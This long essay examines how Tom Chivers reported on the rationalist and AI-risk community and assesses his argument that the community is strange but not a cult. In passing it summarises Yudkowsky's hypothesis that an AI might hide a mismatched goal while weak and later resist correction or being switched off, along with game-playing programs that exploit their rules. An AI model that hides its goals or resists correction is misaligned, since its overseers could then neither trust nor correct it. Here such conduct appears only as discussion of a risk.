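# Sympathetic books by reporters who spent time among the rationalists and AI-risk researchers

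## The rationalist community and the books reporters wrote from inside it

The rationalist community is a network of people, most visible in the San Francisco Bay Area, that grew up around a few blogs in the late 2000s. Its members try to reason better than people ordinarily do, using probability theory and psychological research on cognitive biases. Many of them also think that artificial intelligence could become more capable than humans and cause our extinction or something comparably bad, a possibility usually called AI risk. Some outsiders call the community a cult. A few journalists went to meet the members and wrote books about what they found. One of them, the British science writer Tom Chivers, considered the cult accusation in *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019) and concluded that the rationalists are odd but not a cult.

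### Blogs, institutes and shared houses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded a small non-profit in 2000, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its original project was to work out how to build an AI that would be safe for humans. In 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers on a group blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky posted much of what members call the Sequences there, a very long series of essays on how to think well. In February 2009 he used those essays to launch his own site, LessWrong, where readers could also post.

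In 2010 Yudkowsky began serialising a Harry Potter fan fiction about scientific reasoning, and in a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter said they had found the site through it. Also in 2013, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote for LessWrong, started a blog called Slate Star Codex, and much of the community's attention moved there.

Two other names come up often, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and effective altruism (EA). CFAR, also in the Bay Area, runs workshops that teach reasoning techniques. EA is a movement to do the most good per unit of money or time. Many people belong to both EA and the rationalist community, but the two are distinct. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 called themselves effective altruists. Among effective altruists surveyed in 2014, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, but by 2020 the figure was 8.2%.

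In 2016 Alexander tried to define what makes someone a rationalist, and LessWrong reproduces his answer in its wiki entry on the movement. He described people who met through reading the site and who tend to befriend, work with and date each other. He could not find a belief that set them apart. Plenty of people care about being rational and have never heard of LessWrong, and nearly everyone agrees that Bayesian statistics (a way of revising probabilities as evidence comes in) is useful for some things. He joked that rationalism is the belief that Yudkowsky "is the rightful caliph", then settled on calling it a tribe, formed by people who were a little different to begin with, rallied round a flag and then developed a culture.

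If that is right, the living arrangements are fairly easy to explain. People who had argued online for years about subjects that didn't interest their neighbours wanted to meet. MIRI and CFAR gave some of them jobs in an expensive part of California, where splitting the rent makes sense, and many members there live in group houses, which several unrelated members share. Most LessWrong users in a 2023 survey were between 25 and 35. Unsurprisingly, people of that age who share a home, an employer and in-jokes sometimes date each other. Some are polyamorous, meaning that they have more than one partner with everyone's knowledge. Members are also close because many think theirs is one of the only communities with any chance of preventing human extinction, so for them friendship and work can serve the same cause.

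### The argument about AI

Yudkowsky (2008) set out the argument in a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press). An AI pursues the goal its code gives it, which may not be the goal its makers intended. While the AI is weak, the mismatch can stay hidden because the AI can reach its goal only by doing the useful things its makers expected. But an AI that can rewrite its own code might get better at doing so, and so suddenly surpass human intelligence. Humans could then probably not correct it if it resisted. It could destroy us without malice. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," Yudkowsky wrote, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

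Yudkowsky's main illustration of the hidden mismatch was a story about the US Army, which he warned might be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network on fifty photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and fifty of trees alone. The network then classified another hundred photographs correctly, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise weather. Yudkowsky used the story to criticise the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's proposal to give machines an innate drive towards human happiness, which they would learn to recognise from faces, voices and body language. He suggested that a sufficiently powerful machine of that kind might tile the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that the tank comparison does not apply to reinforcement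 learning in general.

Chivers gave a more everyday example to Anti-Apocalyptus, a newsletter about catastrophic risks. Researchers had evolved programs to play noughts and crosses against each other, and one program started placing its moves billions of squares away from the real board. Its opponent crashed trying to model a board that size and lost by default, so the tactic counted as winning even though nobody had wanted the game played that way.

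Yudkowsky has not softened his position. In 2025 he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that their argument relies heavily on how companies now make AI. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good, which is more like growing a plant than engineering a machine, and the companies cannot tell from those numbers what drives they have produced. Yudkowsky and Soares compare our prospects with those of orangutans, whose forests people clear without wishing them any harm. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the central thesis unproven. The reviewer argues that it depends on how hard alignment (giving an AI the goals we want it to have) turns out to be, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing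 humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

In *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), Chivers gives a "small but non-negligible probability" to the idea that people will one day credit Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a couple of internet forums with having saved the world, in a passage reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution. But he told Anti-Apocalyptus that he donates to malaria and deworming charities, where he thinks his money makes a difference.

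Whether the argument is sound and whether the community is a cult are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A group could be right or wrong about a danger whether or not it is coercive.

### Where the word "cult" came from

The word "cult" was in circulation within a few years of LessWrong's launch, and members themselves worried about it. Some wrote "phyg" instead, which is "cult" with each letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet. According to *Phyg*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, they hoped this would keep the site from ranking highly in Google searches for "cult". The entry says the subject came up because enthusiasts said the site had radically changed their lives and because there was a charismatic leader. In another early discussion, when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute, a member remarked that nobody seemed to be making the accusation seriously but that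 some newcomers did get the impression, and asked whether it was driving intelligent people away.

In July 2012 a New York Observer reporter wrote that the name "rationalists" made the group harder to dismiss as a "doomsday cult". Four years later Alexander found the cult charge common enough to answer in the middle of his definition. He wrote that people who say "cult" have lost their vocabulary for anything between "totally atomized individuals" and an actual cult.

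Several features of the community help explain why people called it a cult. Its founder, Yudkowsky, wrote an enormous amount. Several people told Asterisk, for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, that his Sequences supply the raw material for a cult, because they promise an art of thinking that will fix your problems and admit you to a small elite shaping humanity's future. According to the same article, though, Yudkowsky has little interest in running a cult and has kept his distance from community-building ever since the first group house. The community also predicted a catastrophe that only a few people understood, and its shared houses and polyamory look like a commune to many outsiders. MIRI took donations, and Yudkowsky used his Harry Potter story to raise funds for CFAR.

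In 2010, a LessWrong user posted a thought experiment in which a future AI tortures simulated copies of people who knew it might exist but did nothing to bring it about. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for five years, partly out of concern for readers' distress. The ban drew far more attention to the post than it would otherwise have received.

People who liked the rationalists could feel uneasy too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Book Review*, a 2019 post about Chivers's book, that he had known Hanson since about 2004 and Yudkowsky since about 2006. For years he did not count himself a member of the community, partly because its "cultier aspects" repelled him. He has since moved much closer to it, and Chivers describes him in the book as a rationalist.

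Still, nearly everything on that list is visible from a distance. A coercive group controls its members through pressure, isolation, fear or punishment, so that refusing or leaving becomes very hard. A blog or the number of people in a house doesn't show how hard it is to leave, so someone has to go and talk to the members.

### Reporters with access, and Chivers's book

Here, an insider-access book is one by a reporter who does not belong to the community, has spent real time with members and at their gatherings, and wants to find out whether their ideas are true. This excludes members' memoirs and quick surveys of strange Californian habits. The last condition is important. Aaronson thought Chivers had written nearly the only outsider's account that judged the rationalists' ideas on a scale "from true to false, rather than from quirky to offensive".

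Chivers's place in the community was hard to define. Answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2021, he described himself as "rationalist-adjacent" and said he loved the community but was not really part of it. He pictured a set of circles, with Yudkowsky, Alexander and a couple of others in a room at the centre and people who had once enjoyed a single Slate Star Codex essay on the outside, and put himself somewhere in between. In his *Book review*, McCluskey, mostly an insider since 2012, called Chivers a "quasi-outsider" and the book a sympathetic portrayal. Chivers was close enough to follow the arguments, but he told Anti-Apocalyptus that he never had an all-access pass, so he may not have seen everything.

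Chivers came to the subject from philosophy, which he studied at the University of Liverpool before a master's degree in medical law and ethics at King's College London. The Transmitter's author profile, *Tom Chivers*, lists him at the Daily Telegraph from 2007 to 2014 and at BuzzFeed UK from 2015 to 2018. He took voluntary redundancy from BuzzFeed, partly to write this book. He has won prizes from the Royal Statistical Society for his use of statistics, and he likes to mention that the novelist Terry Pratchett once told him he was "far too nice to be a journalist".

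Weidenfeld & Nicolson bought Chivers's book in 2017 after a three-way auction, under the title *The Rationalists: Artificial Intelligence and the Geeks Who Want to Save the World*. Chivers was already well disposed to his subjects. He told The Bookseller at the time that the movement had "important things to say" about AI, thought, charity and what it means to be human. The hardback came out in June 2019 as *The AI Does Not Hate You: Superintelligence, Rationality and the Race to Save the World*, and Aaronson called it the first book-length examination of the modern rationalist community.

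Hachette's paperback of the book went on sale on 7 January 2021 under a new title, *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*. On the forum, Chivers explained the change with "No big story!" and said that his new editor thought the book was more about the community than about AI and wanted a title to match. He guessed that the underlying reason was disappointing sales, but said he did not know. Paul Crowley, a rationalist who had helped Chivers, added that many people had taken the original title to mean that AI is good. The change led a few readers to think Chivers had written a second book, and *Tom Chivers*, the page about him from his literary agency, Janklow & Nesbit UK, counts the two titles separately. The working title had also put the people first, which supports the new editor's view of the book.

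Chivers concluded that the rationalists were eccentric but not coercive, and so not a cult. One objection is that he liked them too much. Aaronson predicted in 2019 that critics would call Chivers a closet rationalist who could not write about the community with any detachment. Another objection is that the founder, the prophecy, the houses and the money may add up to a cult on any reasonable definition, however pleasant everyone was to a visitor. Critics can also point to what has come out since he wrote, including the Zizians, a splinter group under suspicion over four killings. The dispute is about whether people in the community could say no, or leave, without serious consequences, and whether a friendly reporter could find out.

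## How Tom Chivers reported his book

Chivers spent about three years reading the rationalists before he went to California to meet them. By then he knew their arguments well enough to follow conversations that would have baffled most reporters, and he liked many of those arguments. He had also formed an opinion of the rationalists from their writing before he saw how they lived. He gave his fullest account of his reporting in Clearer Thinking's *Are you a wamb or a nerd?* (2022), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg.

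### From a book review to a book deal

In 2014 Chivers reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the Telegraph. The book is about what might happen if machines became much cleverer than people. Chivers had never thought about AI risk before, and he called the book "a damned hard read". But he grasped Bostrom's central point, the mismatch between a machine's goal and its makers' intentions, which he thinks most other reviewers missed. Many joked about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films. He suspects the Telegraph put a Terminator on his review too, which he says was not his fault.

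Some rationalists emailed him afterwards, including Paul Crowley, a cryptographer at Google. Chivers remembers him calling the review "not dreadful". Crowley also suggested some reading. Chivers enjoyed an essay in which Yudkowsky argues with the philosopher David Chalmers about consciousness, then moved on to Slate Star Codex, and by early 2016 he had finished the Sequences. He was charmed by how the Sequences got out of hand. To explain why AI is a problem, Yudkowsky first had to explain what intelligence is, and then how a machine's would differ from ours, and he ended up building a whole worldview. Chivers compared it to pulling a loose thread on a jumper until the jumper comes apart.

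In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Chivers was working at BuzzFeed by then and wrote about the match. BuzzFeed News' *This Is Why A Computer Winning At Go Is Such A Big Deal* (2016) explains why Go is hard for computers. A chess player has 35 to 38 possible moves on an average turn and a Go player has about 250, so three moves of Go can unfold in more than 15 million ways. No computer can search far ahead through that many possibilities, so DeepMind's program had to learn what a strong position looks like, roughly as human players do. Yudkowsky told BuzzFeed that you should always choose 2016 software on a 1996 computer over 1996 software on a 2016 computer.

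Chivers had also seen a Facebook post about the match in which, as he remembers it, Yudkowsky argued that Go takes much more intuition than chess, so a computer winning at Go was a sign of progress towards more general AI. The post was probably the one that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, republished that month as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*. Yudkowsky (2016) added a note to it saying that the way AlphaGo lost the fourth game had at least partly invalidated what he wrote. Chivers was coming to admire this sort of behaviour. He told Greenberg that he liked the idea of a community that rewards people for admitting they were wrong, and hoped this one really worked that way.

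A literary agent had been taking Chivers to lunch and telling him to write a book, apparently without much idea of what it should be about. After the AlphaGo article, the agent suggested the rationalists. One practical attraction for Chivers was that he had already done much of the research by reading their work. They put together a proposal, which sold in 2017. He left BuzzFeed UK through redundancy late that year, during cuts in which he might well have lost his job anyway, and went freelance in January 2018.

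Chivers is not an investigative reporter. He told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that he is mainly an opinion writer and isn't usually out "meeting anonymous sources in underground car parks". This is not much of a handicap for a book about whether some strange ideas are true, but it matters more when the subject is how people treat each other in private.

Chivers is capable of writing a damaging article about an organisation he thinks is hurting people. In the same session he said that when he has written about quack charities, such as those that tell the parents of autistic children to avoid vaccines, he has fully intended to damage them. To do the same to the rationalists, he would first have had to find people who were hurt, if there were any.

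### Who would talk to him

Chivers stayed in Berkeley in what he calls a "grim Airbnb above a nightclub" and tried to persuade people to be interviewed. A few agreed. He has said that Crowley kindly took him under his wing.

Church Times' *Mind of its own* (2019) reports that Chivers found himself in tears during his research, haunted by something a Google engineer had told him: "I don't expect your children to die of old age." A passage of the book that Marginal Revolution reprinted identifies the engineer as Crowley. Chivers, who has two children, allows that the remark could mean either that they might die young because AI kills everybody or that a friendly AI might help to abolish old age.

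Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, gave Chivers an interview and also took him through internal double crux, a CFAR exercise, to work on his conflicting beliefs about AI. In an interview in early 2021 he named Crowley and Salamon as the two people whose disagreement makes him think, "well, then I'm probably wrong". That is generous to two of his sources, but slightly worrying. He seems to have meant their reasoning, and a reporter can defer to someone about probability theory while keeping an open mind about the organisation they work for. But Salamon was a leader of CFAR, so however honest she was, she could hardly be a neutral witness on how it treated people.

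Scott Alexander also talked to Chivers, but warily. Chivers had heard that Alexander was the nicest man in the world, but found him stand-offish. He didn't hold this against Alexander, because he thinks it's probably wise to start out suspicious of journalists.

Yudkowsky had been willing to comment on AlphaGo, but he refused to give an interview for the book and said he would answer only technical questions. Aaronson wrote in 2019 that Yudkowsky "apparently" answered them by Skype, while Chivers told Greenberg that it was by email. Email is more likely, because Chivers was part of the correspondence and Aaronson wasn't, although Chivers thanked Aaronson for the review in the comments without correcting the point. They may also have used both. In one exchange that Chivers described to Greenberg, Yudkowsky wrote that most people, which Chivers understood to include him, aren't smart enough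 to apply utilitarianism (the view that we should do whatever produces the most wellbeing) case by case and should follow rules instead.

Either way, the founder of the community limited Chivers to technical questions, answered in writing. He can explain why an AI might resist correction that way, probably better than he would aloud, but a reporter learns very little about how he behaves towards followers or what happens when one of them disagrees with him.

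### The warning about a hatchet job

While he was still doing interviews, Chivers introduced himself under his real name on the Slate Star Codex forum on Reddit and invited questions. Some people suggested meetups he could attend. One user told everyone to stay away, saying the book would be a mainstream media hatchet job that made rationalists look weird.

Alexander replied that he had spoken to Chivers, who seemed reasonable. He offered to bet $1,000, with the winnings going to charity, that an independent judge would not find the book a hatchet job. As Chivers remembers it, the other man conceded a couple of years later and said he would pay. Chivers hoped Alexander had earned "maximum rationalist points" by sending the money to MIRI or GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and not to a donkey sanctuary.

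Greenberg loved the story, but the bet could only settle whether the book was unfair to the rationalists, not whether it was too kind to them. Alexander was also vouching for Chivers to the people he wanted to meet, before there was a book to read. This presumably made some of them more willing to talk to him. Alexander might not have vouched for a journalist who had come to ask about mistreatment.

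Chivers was hurt by the warning, since he thinks of himself as quite a nice guy, but he later decided that it made sense. He thinks many rationalists say what seems true to them without checking how other people will hear it. His example is someone who remarks that the Wehrmacht, Nazi Germany's army, was an efficient fighting force and that we could learn from how it worked. A rationalist would take this as a claim about organisation, but plenty of other people would hear praise for Nazis. The abuse surprises the speaker, who has said a dozen similar things without trouble. People who can't predict which remark will draw abuse learn to say nothing to journalists.

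The blogger John Nerst invented "wamb", the odd word in the podcast's title, as the opposite of "nerd". It means a person who cares more about social harmony than about being correct. Chivers thinks journalism attracts wambs and the rationalist community attracts nerds, so interviews between them often go wrong. Greenberg's simpler theory was that rationalists explain their ideas to a journalist and then find that the article is about their strangest social customs. Chivers admitted that he had to include some polyamory in his book too, because it is a real feature of the community.

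These theories probably explain most of the nervousness Chivers met. But people who have mistreated someone will turn down interviews, just as people who are afraid of mockery will, so he couldn't tell from being kept at a distance whether anything was wrong.

### Pizza and AI risk

Chivers went to meetups in London and Berkeley, and the lack of small talk surprised him most. He would sit down, order a pizza and expect somebody to ask how he or the kids were, but the conversation went straight to AI risk or to whether we are living in a simulation. He is a nervous talker who jokes when a silence gets awkward, and he says the jokes landed like a book hitting the floor of a silent library.

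The group at the London meetup spent about an hour agreeing on rules for the discussion, such as holding up a ball when you wanted to speak, and about half an hour on the discussion itself. Chivers found this sweet, though not much like his usual evenings in London pubs.

In Berkeley, Chivers met Katja Grace, who researches when AI is likely to reach various abilities. She asked why he wanted to write the book. He said something about explaining rationalist beliefs to the world, and then apparently gave a second reason that didn't fit with the first. Most people would have missed the inconsistency or been too polite to mention it, but Grace asked him which reason he meant. He can no longer remember what the two reasons were, though they might have shown whether he had come to investigate the rationalists or to explain them.

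Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, told Chivers that a book on this subject could be really good, and that he would be highly confident in the result if he could jump into Chivers's body and write it himself. Chivers included the remark in the book.

Chivers says he needed about half an hour to get used to all this and stop taking offence. He came to think it was a good way to run a social group.

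Chivers's description seems to be accurate. One of the people who run LessWrong read his sentence about small talk aloud to several colleagues, who thought it fitted them pretty well. A visitor is also well placed to get this right, because hardly anyone puts on a ruder manner than usual for a stranger, and the people he describes in London and Berkeley behaved in much the same way. Grace and Shlegeris made no effort to charm him, even though he was about to describe them in print.

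### How much of the community he saw

Aaronson wrote that the book rests on in-person conversations with many of the notable figures in and around the community, in the Bay Area and beyond. Chivers described his reporting more modestly, telling Greenberg that "a few people" let him interview them and that he had met self-declared rationalists in person "a few times now". Both accounts can be true, since a community this small doesn't have many notable figures. Chivers gave no total, and he didn't say how long he stayed in California.

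Chivers was reading from 2014 to 2016 and sold the book in 2017. The same member of the LessWrong team noticed that much of what the book describes happened in 2017, and that the latest reference seemed to be to something in early 2018. So most of the reporting probably took place in 2017, with perhaps some in early 2018.

Chivers stayed above the nightclub on the Berkeley trip he described, not in a group house, and he didn't tell Greenberg whether he visited one. This gap matters because he also puts the people who live in Berkeley group houses and exist "entirely economically" inside the community at the centre of his set of circles. They could lose their home and job over a quarrel, while someone who comes to a London meetup once a month can stop coming. If anyone in the community was under heavy pressure, it was probably someone near the centre, and Chivers would learn nothing about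 it from an evening of pizza in London.

Chivers also didn't mention looking for people who had left, or tell Greenberg about meeting anyone with a grievance, though he may have looked for or met such people. The book does contain unfriendly voices. According to the Spectator, one sceptic in it calls the rationalists a "sex cult". Chivers also quotes feminist bloggers who attacked Aaronson, and he interviewed someone who passed on an unhappy piece of community gossip, leaving out the names of those involved.

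Chivers printed criticism as well as compliments. Robin Hanson, who helped start the rationalist movement, is quite rude about the people who joined him. In a passage that McCluskey reproduces, Hanson compares them to the staff of Xanadu, an early hypertext project, who were "full of themselves" and had to do everything differently, down to how they arranged their screens. But a founder who thinks the rationalists are vain and a sceptic who thinks they are ridiculous can't tell us much about whether people can leave. Someone who had tried to leave would be a better source.

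### What his access was good for

Chivers's method worked best on the arguments. McCluskey normally avoids books by science writers because he expects good stories and shallow understanding, but he found Chivers surprisingly careful to read a lot and to write only what he understood. He often thought Chivers was close but not quite right, but usually blamed the rationalists for explaining themselves badly. McCluskey says the book covers nearly every claim by Yudkowsky and Bostrom that a layman could follow. Chivers could cover so much mainly because he had spent three years reading, and meeting the people let him test what he had read.

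According to Aaronson, Chivers kept challenging the rationalists he met, often with objections that would refute their worldview if correct. They seemed to enjoy it, and didn't go quiet or leave angrily, which Aaronson says matches his own experience exactly. This is decent evidence that they aren't a cult in one common sense, a group whose members recite a doctrine and treat doubters as enemies.

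Chivers's experience is weaker evidence about coercion. People can enjoy arguing with a short-term visitor who thinks AI risk is nonsense and still make life very unpleasant for a junior employee who says the director is treating people badly, or for a housemate who refuses to join an experiment in group living. Chivers had no reason to be present when employees or housemates raised such objections, and nobody had much reason to tell him about it afterwards.

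The way he got his interviews makes this worse. He could only talk to people willing to talk to a journalist, and frightened people usually aren't. People who had left would not normally be at a meetup, and an introduction from Crowley would lead mostly to people who got on with Crowley. When a forum user later asked him how to deal with the media, Chivers advised effective altruists to find journalists they trusted. This is sensible advice for them, but it gives readers a reason for caution, because if everyone follows it, the reporters who get access will mostly be those whom members expect to like the community.

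Chivers's view of the community could be partial, as his coverage of CFAR shows. The exercise with Salamon is the only part of CFAR's teaching that McCluskey discusses from the book. He thought Chivers described it very well but put it at "maybe 3%" of what CFAR teaches, and compared the description to a blind man's clear account of the upper half of an elephant's trunk. McCluskey was complaining about the book's treatment of rationality, not hinting at anything sinister. But CFAR's workshops were one of the main places where members practised these techniques on each other, and a session with one of its leaders is a small sample of that practice.

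Chivers also missed, or at least left out, some harmless things. In June 2017 a new team announced that it was reviving LessWrong, whose readers had mostly drifted off to other blogs. The book doesn't mention the revival. Its chapter on the scattering of the community says there is no longer a central hub, and the book reports explanations for what Chivers calls the site's "semi-death", including Hanson's remark about Xanadu. The LessWrong team member who pointed out the omission was sad about it, but acknowledged that in 2017 it might not have been obvious that the revival would succeed, and that perhaps the people Chivers was meeting didn't bring it up. If so, he spent time among the rationalists in the year they relaunched their main website without hearing enough about it to include it, though the team had announced it publicly and would have been pleased to tell him. He was much less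 likely to hear about something that people wanted to keep quiet.

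## Chivers's case that the rationalists are strange but not a cult

In an interview in early 2021, Chivers called the rationalists "a fascinating group of truth-seekers and weirdos". He takes up the cult accusation in a part of his book titled "Dark Sides", which has four chapters according to the table of contents on Barnes & Noble's website. The first, "Are they a cult?", is fourteen pages long. The next, "You can't psychoanalyse your way to the truth", is three pages long, and the other two are short chapters on feminism and neoreaction, a movement hostile to democracy.

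Chivers concludes that the rationalists are not a cult. Several Goodreads reviews describe parts of his reasoning, and together with his interviews they are enough to reconstruct the main steps of his argument, though not its exact wording or order. Goodreads lists the book under its working title, *The Rationalists* (Chivers, 2019).

### Sex, houses and money

Chivers includes the accusation in its crudest form, from two hostile critics. Andrew Sabisky, a British forecaster, told him the rationalist community was a sex cult, and David Gerard, a Wikipedia administrator who has attacked the rationalists for years, called it a "money-spinning cult". The blogger TracingWoodgrains, who is openly hostile to Gerard, describes him as one of the rationalists' "longest-standing malicious critics".

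Gavin, a Goodreads reviewer, thought both men argued so badly that readers would notice their prejudice. If so, Chivers had an easy job, since it is much simpler to answer someone who says "sex cult" than a former employee or housemate with a specific complaint.

Chivers writes at length about polyamory. In a sex cult, a leader or the group pressures people into sex they would otherwise refuse. Polyamory, which means having several partners with everyone's knowledge, can involve that kind of pressure, but everyone involved can also be perfectly happy. On Clearer Thinking, Greenberg pointed out to Chivers that polyamory is far more common among rationalists than in most places, but that those who practise it are still a minority. This counts against the idea that it is a condition of membership.

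The polyamory probably didn't start with the rationalists either. Chivers remarks that many people would find it hard not to be jealous. McCluskey replied in his review that his own jealousy "melted away" when his Bay Area circles adopted polyamory or something like it, shortly before the rationalists became a distinct culture. That makes it look more like a local custom than a doctrine of Yudkowsky's. But McCluskey's story also shows how much the people around you can change what you feel. In a house where everyone else is polyamorous, someone who would rather not be might find it hard to say so, even if nobody orders them to take part. A visitor who meets housemates who seem cheerful still can't tell what would happen to one who said no.

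The shared houses are easier to defend. Sharing a home in an expensive city is normal for people in their twenties, and most people who read the blogs don't live in one of these houses. The worry is about people who get their home, friends and salary from the same small circle, because a landlord, a friend and a boss each have some power over you, and that power adds up when they all know each other.

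Gerard's phrase implies that somebody is getting rich, but two companies founded by rationalists, the medical research company MetaMed and the ambitious wiki Arbital, both failed. Robin Hanson blamed the rationalists' habit of trying to reinvent everything, and Chivers answered that plenty of other Silicon Valley start-ups fail in the same way. Donations to MIRI are different because donors don't expect a profit, but flood-relief charities also ask for money because of a disaster. Whether such appeals are exploitative depends on what the organisation tells donors, what it does with the money and how it treats people who stop giving.

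### An argument borrowed from Scott Alexander

Chivers doesn't deny that the rationalists look like a cult in some ways. But according to Dan Elton, a Goodreads reviewer who regularly attends LessWrong meetups, Chivers says that people who call the rationalists a cult are committing what Scott Alexander calls the "noncentral fallacy".

Another reader, Ziqin Ng, took an example from the book. Suppose someone objects to a statue of Martin Luther King because King was a criminal. King did break the law when he protested against segregation, so you will lose the argument if you deny it. A better reply is that he was a very untypical criminal. People disapprove of criminals because they imagine someone greedy who preys on the innocent, and King was not like that. The objector is applying the disapproval people feel for typical criminals to a man who shares only the label.

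"Cult" can mislead people in the same way. They think of a leader who takes his followers' savings, sleeps with whomever he likes and won't let anyone phone their mother. The rationalists have a famous founder, some unusual houses and a prediction of doom. You could call that a cult if you wanted to, and it would be a bit pointless to argue about the dictionary. But your listeners would feel a horror that the houses and the prediction haven't earned. (A writer for Asterisk later called some groups in the community "wildly dysfunctional" to avoid arguing about what counts as a cult, though the article's own title uses the word.)

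Alexander's idea is the best part of Chivers's case, because it explains why even a long list of resemblances to a cult can't settle the matter. We know from King's life that he didn't prey on anyone, so we can be confident that he was an atypical criminal. With the rationalists, we know what to look for, but somebody still has to investigate whether anyone in the community traps or exploits members, which is the point in dispute.

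It is also slightly awkward that Chivers uses a rationalist's idea to argue that the rationalists are not a cult. The idea is a good one regardless of who thought of it. But a reporter who has absorbed a group's ways of arguing will find its defences more natural than its critics' attacks, and should probably make a bit more effort to consider the attacks.

### The argument step by step

With the missing steps filled in, the strongest version of Chivers's argument looks something like this:

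1. The community has a founder with a large following, a prediction of disaster, shared houses, a good deal of polyamory and organisations that ask for donations. *Anyone can observe this, and Chivers accepts it.*
2. People object to cults because cults typically trap members, exploit them for sex or money and punish them for doubting. *This is a claim about what people mean by the word.*
3. A shared house or a prediction of disaster is therefore damning only if it comes with control of that kind. *This is Alexander's point about untypical cases.*
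4. Rationalists tolerate disagreement and even enjoy it. *Chivers observed this when he was the one disagreeing. For disagreements among members, he had their public arguments and their word.*
5. Members choose their houses and partners freely and can leave without punishment. *This rests almost entirely on members' word.*
6. Donors give willingly, and the money pays for research and teaching. *American charities file public tax returns, so anyone can check part of this, but the willingness rests on donors' word.*
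7. So the rationalists are at most a very untypical cult, and the word misleads people about them.

The conclusion follows if the steps are true. Chivers was in a good position to judge whether rationalists tolerate disagreement, and the public record supports his view that they do. When Hanson was rude about the rationalists in the book, McCluskey, an insider, thought Hanson was partly right. Alexander, probably the community's most popular writer, isn't its founder and often worries that he might be wrong. Aaronson called him "perhaps the least culty cult leader in human history".

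Chivers praised the rationalists for rewarding people who show their reasoning and admit mistakes. Greenberg added that rewarding people for finding flaws in each other's arguments is also valuable, but said that some people are afraid to give their opinion on LessWrong because they expect others to tear it to shreds. Chivers answered that the thing to reward is humility about your own beliefs. But people can welcome criticism in principle and still make it frightening for anyone who isn't quick or confident. This isn't cultish, and academic seminars are often the same, but it means that someone watching a lively argument in the pub learns mostly about the people who like arguing.

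The claim that members can leave freely is the weakest and most important part of Chivers's case. He quotes Alexander's description of the community as an awkward mixture of successful Google engineers and clever autistic fourteen-year-olds who hadn't fitted in at school and "decided that this was Their Tribe Now". The engineers can presumably look after themselves, but leaving would be miserable for someone who had never had friends before, even if everyone were nice about it.

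Losing most of one's friends by leaving wouldn't make the community coercive, since someone who quits a church choir may lose most of theirs too. It would be coercive if other people deliberately punished those who left, for example by shunning them or threatening to ruin them. Chivers doesn't seem to have found anything like this. Given whom he met, this is some evidence that it wasn't common, and much weaker evidence that it never happened.

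Chivers did report some ugly stories. Gavin summed up the dark side of the community, as Chivers presents it, as the odd far-rightist and "two gendered tragedies". In its defence, he argued that you can make any large group look evil by picking out its worst members. If LessWrong has 100,000 visitors a month and 1% of people are sociopaths, then 1,000 of the visitors are sociopaths. Even if 99% of visitors never comment, that leaves ten sociopathic commenters a month, which is enough for a horrible article.

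The base-rate argument is a fair reply to someone who condemns every reader of a website because of a few anecdotes. It doesn't help much with the people in Berkeley, who are far fewer and much more involved with each other. A base rate also doesn't show how a group responds to complaints. Any group can have the bad luck to include someone who has to be thrown out after a complaint. But the group has a problem of its own if, instead of taking the complaint seriously, the others close ranks because they think the culprit is important to saving the world.

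### Why motives can't settle the question about AI

The next chapter is about a different mistake critics often make, which is to explain belief in AI risk by what rationalists get out of it. Chivers discusses a remark by the journalist Dylan Matthews, which Gavin roughly paraphrases as "of course people in Silicon Valley think good software will save the world". Elsewhere in the book, Brooks (presumably the roboticist Rodney Brooks) complains that nobody worried about AI safety has ever worked on AI itself.

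Even if Matthews is right that programmers like the idea of AI risk because it makes programmers the heroes, a powerful AI with the wrong goal might still resist being switched off. Its behaviour wouldn't depend on the character of the people who predicted it, so to find out how it would behave you have to examine their argument rather than their psychology.

Chivers is right about this, but motives sometimes matter. If you can't follow an argument and have to take someone's word for it, it makes sense to ask what they gain if you believe them. That is why people distrust a tobacco company's research on lung cancer. Chivers had spent three years on the arguments, so he could mostly ignore the motives. Someone who believes in AI risk only because clever people in Berkeley do should give those people's motives more weight.

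On Clearer Thinking, Chivers used an idea from the writer Kevin Simler, who compares beliefs to the employees of a business in a corrupt town. The business hires most of them because they are good at their jobs, but it hires the mayor's nephew because it would suffer if it didn't. People hold a "crony belief", like the nephew, because of how others will treat them, whether or not it helps them predict anything. A crony belief can still be true. Chivers's example was his own belief in climate change, which he thinks is true but which would also be extremely awkward to reject in north London, where he lives.

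AI risk is surely a crony belief for some people in Berkeley, who hold it because it can bring them friends and sometimes a job, but it might still be true.

One of the people Chivers interviewed had a better objection than Matthews or Brooks. He worried that rationalists are too alike, and compared them to a field of identical plants that one virus could wipe out. If everyone's personality has holes in the same places, he said, they could all adopt a "bad meme" without realising. Chivers asked whether AI risk was one. The man wasn't sure, but thought the possibility was worth worrying about.

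His worry is a reason to give less weight to rationalists' agreement with each other, since a hundred people with the same blind spot aren't much more reliable than one. He wasn't claiming to know what any of them privately thought, and the worry doesn't require them to be a cult. A group could be kind, open and easy to leave, and still be wrong about AI because everyone in it took similar degrees and read the same blogs.

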